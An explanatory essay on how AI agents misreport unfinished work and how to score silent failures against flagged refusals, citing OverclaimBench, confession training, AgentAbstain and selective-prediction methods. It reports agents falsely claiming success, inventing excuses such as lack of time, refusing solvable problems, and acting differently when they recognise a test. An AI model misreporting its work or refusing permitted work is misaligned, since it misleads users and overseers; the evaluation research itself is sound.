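OpenAI has tried a more direct approach. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company reported in 2025 that training on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure had reduced false claims of the kind o3 made. Any claim of success on an infeasible task is false, so the grader doesn't have to search the agent's record for skipped work.

The GPT-5.6 models came out after that training, and in OverclaimBench they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. So the training did not produce models that reliably admit to unfinished work. But it may still have had an effect, because OverclaimBench had no version of GPT-5.6 without the training to compare against, and such a version might have done worse. OverclaimBench also tested a different situation from the one in the training. An agent that has learned to admit that a file is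 missing has not necessarily learned to admit that it skipped a file it could have opened, which requires reporting its own choice rather than an obstacle.

OpenAI's own estimates suggest some progress in ordinary chats. For its 2026 GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report, OpenAI simulated how the strongest version, Sol, would reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and found that it misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The results for coding agents were less encouraging. The card lists overclaiming success among common but less serious kinds of misbehaviour, and describes a case in which Sol updated a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

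*Training LLMs for honesty via confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach from OpenAI, in which the model answers and then gives a separate account of its shortcomings. The training rewards this confession only for honesty, and the reward does not affect the score for the answer. An agent that claimed to have read all 240 proofs would therefore lose no reward by confessing that it had opened 74.

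This fits Greenblatt's observation that models often admit to unfinished work when asked. A system could request a confession after every large batch and show it to the user. Confessions probably help most when the model skipped items or changed its method, because its record shows that it did. They can't reveal labels that the model wrongly believes are right.

### Excuses, new tasks and changing limits

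Training a model to admit its limits may also give it a way to avoid work. When a reviewing model pointed out missing parts, Greenblatt's agents often replied that there was no time, though they had no time limit, or that the missing part was already documented as a limitation. Instructions to fix problems instead of documenting them helped only partly. GPT-5.6's system card includes a related test for agents that ask for unnecessary confirmation to avoid a task they could already do.

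Under the proposed batch reward, a model that stops early gives up 0.98 points for each review it could have labelled, so it should normally keep going. But if a penalty for long answers took away more than 0.98 points for each extra label, the model would score highest by labelling nothing and listing all 500 reviews as undone.

The developer also needs to check the model's reason for stopping. A model could correctly list 280 unread reviews but falsely give the batch size as its reason for stopping. During training, the developer could test that reason by telling the model to continue. If it then labelled the remaining reviews well, the grader could penalise the false reason without penalising the accurate list.

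A model may also apply a learned warning to the wrong tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* tried training models to imitate a fixed set of correct solutions and suitable refusals. This worked fairly well on Countdown. On Sudoku, the two models had solved about half the puzzles before training, but afterwards they refused more than 90% and solved none. They had apparently learned to refuse unfamiliar or long problems, whether or not they could solve them. CaRL did much better on Sudoku, but it was tested only on single problems with definite answers.

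Smyth and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that standard safety training removed certain kinds of bad behaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests of agents. A developer who trained warnings in chat would therefore need to test them separately on agents that review files.

A model's limits also change during training. Qwen3-14B's success rate on Countdown puzzles was four percentage points higher after CaRL than before, so some refusals that were right at the start would have been wrong by the end. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, measures the model's success rate on each question beforehand and sets the reward for refusing to 1 minus that rate. During training, it raises that reward if the model refuses too rarely and lowers it if the model refuses too often. Gao and colleagues re-estimate the model's ability from each group of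 answers, which should follow its progress more closely.

Training a stronger model on refusals generated with an older one can also cause false alarms. Developers can avoid this by generating new examples from each model's own successes and failures, as CaRL does.

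## How should silent partial failure and flagged refusal be scored?

A good score penalises silent failures more than flagged ones, and also penalises false alarms. Plain accuracy gives silent and flagged failures the same score, zero. Scoring flags fairly also requires knowing whether a flagged batch would have failed, which ordinary tests don't measure.

### A test for one model and one task

The following test works for any task with known answers, such as labelling film reviews:

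1. **Set the standard.** For example, a batch counts as good if at least 98% of its labels are right.
2. **Choose items the model gets right one at a time.** This stops hard items from looking like an effect of batch size. An item that the model gets right 90% of the time still has a 73% chance of passing three trials, so it is worth running the surviving items alone once more to measure the remaining error rate.
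3. **Build batches of increasing size.** A reasonable plan is 100 random batches each of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 items. The five samples per size that Chen and colleagues drew for each task can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 90%. With 100 batches, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points either way.
4. **Run each batch with an ordinary prompt.** Record the share of items the model got right, which items are missing, and the full text of any flag.
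5. **Run each batch again in a new session, with an instruction to attempt every item.** The results show whether the flagged batches would have failed.

At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices and 136 tokens per review, both passes together would cost about $140, or considerably more with reasoning switched on.

The second pass adapts a method from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which first let models decline factual questions and then repeated the declined ones without that option. With batches, it is better to repeat all of them, because the new instruction may itself make the model more thorough or more careless. Comparing the two attempts at each unflagged batch would measure that effect.

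A single repeat can also mislead. Suppose a model flags 55 batches, each with a 9% chance of success. All 55 warnings are justified, but about five of the batches will succeed on the second pass by luck, making their warnings look like false alarms. Repeating the second pass several times and averaging the results would mostly solve this.

The tester can then plot the success rate and the flag rate against batch size. In this invented example, Model B's warnings are useful because they become more common as its success rate falls. The other model has the same success rates, but it adds its caveat regardless of batch size.

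| Items | Good batches when the model attempts everything | Model B's flag rate | Flag rate with a habitual caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 2% | 60% |
| 100 | 96% | 5% | 62% |
| 200 | 80% | 21% | 61% |
| 500 | 30% | 55% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 93% | 60% |

Since Model B could produce a rising flag rate just by counting items, the tester should also compare batches of the same size.

### Two models with the same ability

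If made to attempt all 100 batches of 500 items, Model A and Model B would each get 30 batches right. Model A never flags anything.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good result, no flag | 30 | 25 |
| Flagged, but would have been good | 0 | 5 |
| Flagged, and would have failed | 0 | 50 |
| Silent failure | 70 | 20 |

Model A is more accurate, at 30% to Model B's 25%. But most users would be better off with Model B, because 56% of its unflagged results are good, compared with 30% of Model A's. Since 56% is still a poor rate, Model B's unflagged results also need checking at this batch size.

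A score of +1 for a good result, 0 for a flag and −1 for a silent failure reverses the order of the two models. Model A gets 30 − 70 = −40, and Model B gets 25 − 20 = +5. The −1 penalty is arbitrary, so other values are worth trying.

| Penalty for a silent failure | Model A | Model B | A model that flags and declines every batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 1 | −40 | 5 | 0 |
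| 4 | −250 | −55 | 0 |

With a penalty of *λ* per silent failure, Model A scores 30 − 70*λ* and Model B scores 25 − 20*λ*. The scores are equal at *λ* = 0.1, so Model A is the better choice only for someone who would accept more than ten extra silent failures to gain one extra good result.

Above a penalty of 1.25, Model B also scores below zero, and declining everything scores best. That result is fair for these batches. With a penalty of 4, for example, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. But judging the whole model by these batches would be unfair, because it handles 99% of batches of 50 well, so a tester should publish scores for every batch size.

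*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) used a penalty of 4 to score products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and also reported plain accuracy. The researchers did not tell the products about the penalty, so they measured the behaviour customers would get.

Large penalties for wrong answers distort the average when a tester combines results from users with different needs. A user who wants answers only above 99% confidence implies a penalty of 99, so that user's results would dominate the average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this by basing scores on the required confidence *τ*. A correct answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong one loses *τ*, and an abstention earns 0. At *τ* = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *τ* on average. It is therefore still worth giving only when *p*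 exceeds *τ*, but no single answer can gain or lose more than one point.

### How good are the flags?

A single score doesn't show why a model did well, so it helps to report three rates beside it:

- **Precision** is the share of flags that were justified. For Model B, it is 50 out of 55, or 91%.
- **Recall** is the share of failures that the model flagged. Here it is 50 out of 70, or 71%.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of good results that the model flagged. Here it is 5 out of 30, or 17%.

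The last figure is uncertain because it rests on only 30 batches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

Precision depends heavily on how often batches fail. At 500 items, 70% of batches fail, so a model that flagged batches at random would have a precision of about 70%. Suppose only 10% of batches failed at a smaller size, such as 100 items. If Model B kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would drop to 32%, and about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

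Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, uses F1 to measure how well they recognise when to refuse. On the 100 batches, Model B's F1 is 0.80. A model that flagged every batch would score higher, with 70% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.82, but its flags wouldn't show the user which batches had failed. *RefusalBench* also reports the false-alarm rate, which would be 100% for that model.

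Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall solves this problem. Model B gets 71% − 17%, or about 55 percentage points, while a model that always flags and a model that never flags both get zero. This difference, known as Youden's index, ignores how serious each kind of mistake is, so it can supplement the penalty score but not replace it.

Another way to avoid rewarding constant flagging is to test agents on paired tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores zero, and choosing between them at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

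A batch version could pair 50 reviews with 500. The pair would count only if the model completed the small batch well without flagging it and flagged the large one, and if the second pass confirmed that the model fails the large batch. The tester should still publish the results for each half separately, because models with similar overall scores can behave differently. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it declined 79.0% of the tasks it should have declined, compared with Gemini's 65.4%. Gemini did better on the tasks it should have carried out, scoring 90.5% to Claude's 76.5%.

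Developers can also change how often a model flags by adding a line to the prompt, which may alter its score even if its judgement is no better. When Pan, Xu and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt encouraged refusals, a weighted score of accuracy and refusals changed a great deal. They propose a Refusal Index, which runs from −1 to 1 and estimates how closely a model's tendency to refuse follows its tendency to be wrong, with 0 meaning no relationship. Across five models, the index varied about a fifth as much as the weighted score. By their method, Model B in the example has an index of about 0.73, and Model A has none because it never flags.

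### Risk, coverage and the reject option

Model B's 55 flags reflect one level of caution. If the model also output a confidence level for each batch, a developer could choose a stricter or looser threshold and withhold every result below it. The confidence levels in this table are invented, but the results at a 50% threshold match the earlier example.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Batches accepted | Good results | Silent failures | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
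|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 70% | 25 | 18 | 7 | 11 | −10 |
| 50% | 45 | 25 | 20 | 5 | −55 |
| None | 100 | 30 | 70 | −40 | −250 |

With a penalty of 4, Model B scored worse than a model that declines everything. It does better with a threshold of 90%, so its earlier score was partly due to a poorly chosen threshold.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the standard terms for this trade-off. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. At a threshold of 50%, Model B has 45% coverage and a selective risk of 20/45, or 44%. Plotting the two for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010).

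Two reference lines make the curve easier to read. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, notes that rejecting cases at random leaves the risk unchanged, which gives a flat line, here at 70%. The other line represents a model with perfect foresight, which would accept all 30 good batches before any bad ones. At 45% coverage, it would also accept 15 failures, for a risk of 33%. Model B's 44% risk at that coverage is much closer to the best possible result than to chance. The curve also shows how many batches a user can accept at a given risk tolerance. Someone who accepts a 10% risk can use Model B's results for only 10% of the batches.

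Selective risk can hide the total amount of harm because it leaves out the rejected cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) therefore also defines a generalized risk, the number of silent failures divided by all cases. This risk is 70% for Model A and 20% for Model B.

They also criticise the usual summary of a risk-coverage curve, the area under it, for giving too much weight to failures that the model was confident about. With 100 batches, a failure in the batch ranked first for confidence adds about seven times as much to the area as a failure in the batch ranked fiftieth. With generalized risk, it adds about twice as much. A confident failure may deserve extra weight, but the tester should choose that weight deliberately. Switching to the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of the six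 datasets that Traub and colleagues examined.

The idea of letting a classifier decline uncertain cases is much older than language models. Chow described the best rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version based on penalties. That version has the same form as the rule for warnings: the classifier rejects a case when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

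Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. Under the scoring above, with a penalty of 1, Model B would accept every batch above 50% confidence and score 5. Raising the threshold to 70% increases the score to 11 because the model is overconfident. Only 7 of the 20 batches between 50% and 70% confidence turned out well. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A developer could similarly set a threshold for each kind of batch, choosing it with one set of test results and checking it with another.

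### Partial results and vague caveats

The scoring so far treats a flagged batch as if it contained no work, which is too harsh on a useful partial result. Suppose a model labels 400 of 500 reviews, gets 392 right, and lists the other 100 as undone. It has saved the user a lot of work. Another model labels the same 400 equally well but doesn't mention that the other 100 are undone.

Two numbers describe these results well. Both models correctly labeled 78% of the items. The share wrong or missing without notice was 1.6% for the first model and 21.6% for the second. A tester who needs a single score can add up points for each item, as in the training reward proposed earlier, which gives the first model 384 and the second 284.

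A model may also complete the whole batch and mark the labels it doubts. If it marks 60 labels and these include 20 of its 25 errors, the user can check them in 15 minutes instead of spending two hours on all 500. Five errors would remain. Only a third of the marks would be on real errors, but checking a false one takes just 15 seconds. Precision therefore matters much less for marks on single items than for a warning that stops the whole job.

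*AgentAbstain* gives an agent no credit for expressing doubts while taking the action it should have declined. That makes sense for its tasks, in which an agent might cancel a flight before noticing that it can't book another. The same rule suits deleting a batch of files, but it is too strict for labeling a batch of items, where a complete answer with a specific warning is often more useful than a refusal.

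Vague caveats are harder to score. Suppose Model A added "These results may contain errors" to every reply. If that counted as a flag, all 70 silent failures would become flagged failures, and the model's score would rise from −40 to 0. With a penalty of 4, it would beat Model B, even though the user would be no better off.

One remedy is to score caveats by whether they help a reader tell good results from bad ones. The tester can show someone only the caveats from one good batch and one failed batch, and ask which batch failed. If the model uses the same sentence every time, people will be right half the time. If it writes "I was unsure about 90 of these" for one batch and "I was unsure about 4" for the other, they should do better. When a caveat predicts a number of errors, the tester can compare it with the actual number.

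Some wording will still be borderline, so it is sensible to report the results twice, once counting vague caveats as flags and once not. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on agents that stopped without explaining why, which happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined. These runs normally received no credit, but giving them partial credit left the ranking of models almost unchanged, which made the ranking more convincing.

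The second pass can also test the reason a model gives for its flag. If the model truthfully said that it had stopped after 180 reviews and then labels all 500 well on the second pass, the tester should record the unfinished work as a fault and the disclosure as accurate, rather than score the report as a false alarm.

### Checking claims against records

The items in this test have known labels, but when an agent's work has no answer key, developers often use another model as the judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well such judges detect false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task that failed.

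One part of the study used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as payments and shopping through simulated apps. When an agent finishes, it can write "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program separately checks whether it did the task. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. Advani counted only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, since two others wrote "success" whenever they finished. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

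If "fail" counts as a flag, the published counts imply perfect precision, since all 454 flags were correct, but only 24% recall. The agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those claims were false.

Advani then gave three judge models lists of the agents' actions and asked whether each agent had completed its task. The best AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. Advani attributes this to the judges relying on surface signs and treating long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. But the test compared false successes with failures that the agents had reported. Every run had failed, so a judge that correctly answered "no" each time would also have scored about 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges couldn't recognise failure.

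A second test, on customer-service conversations, is more informative because it compared false successes with real ones. The best of five judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an AUROC of 0.64, even though some prompts included a checklist or the full task specification. It reached that score when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58, so the agent's account of its own work seems to have misled the judge.

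The judges also rated failed runs as more likely to be failures when the agent admitted the failure than when it claimed success. A developer who ranked models with such a judge would therefore place an agent that admitted a problem below one that hid the same problem.

When each method could select 10% of the conversations for human review, a simple classifier trained on word patterns found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's selections were false alarms, and its AUROC fell from about 0.83 to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier is useful for deciding which conversations to review first, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a task succeeded.

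Newer judges may do better than these, some of which date from 2024, but it is still safer to give a judge less to decide. In OverclaimBench, a program worked out which files the agent had touched, and the judge only had to compare the report with that list. Liu and colleagues counted an agent as having held back only if both the record of its actions and a judge's reading of its final message showed that it had. In 115 runs, the agent claimed to have declined after taking the action or producing the work. The record revealed this in 98 of them. The other 17 came from tasks where the deliverable was a written answer, so there was no forbidden action to find.

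Software can check everything in a batch except the wording of the flag, which needs some checking by hand. Advani's study compared automated judgments of whether an agent had admitted failure with a human reader's. In a sample of conversations, a list of typical phrases matched the human's judgment in 91.5% of cases, and GPT-5 matched it in 83.5%.

### Output formats and models that recognise a test

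If the prompt demands 500 labels and nothing else, the tester can't tell whether a model that reports no problems detected any. To find out, the tester can run the same batches in three formats: ordinary prose, a strict list of labels, and a structured list with an optional field for unfinished or doubtful items. If the model flags half of the failures in prose and none in the strict list, the developer should change the format before retraining it.

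The tester should score the first reply, even if it breaks the format, because an automatic retry could discard a warning. Replies that break off at the length limit need their own category. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts empty and truncated answers as errors, which is reasonable for short factual questions. In a batch, a list that visibly stops at review 310 is less misleading than a complete list with invented labels, but the user still gets no explicit warning.

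Telling the model how the test works can also change the result. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models prompts that stated the penalty for a wrong answer, up to 100 points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared several wordings, some stating the required confidence directly and others stating a penalty that implied it. These prompts test whether a model can follow a stated rule about risk, but few users will state one. The main score should therefore come from ordinary prompts. A second run could add a sentence such as "I need at least 99% of these to be right" to see whether the model flags more batches when the standard is higher.

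A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test without being told. Smyth and colleagues tried to prevent this in OverclaimBench by using neutral prompts, avoiding test-like wording and asking no questions afterwards. If models make more false claims when they think nobody is checking, the true rates are higher than the published ones. The batch test is at particular risk of being recognised if it uses film reviews from a well-known research dataset, which the model may have seen in training.

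Private test items and randomly ordered batch sizes help, but the best check is to compare the results with real use. A shop that regularly has a model label customer comments could remove the customers' names from some past batches and check a random sample of the labels by hand. If the model flagged 55% of test batches of 500 but only 10% of equally difficult real ones, the shop should rely on the 10% figure.
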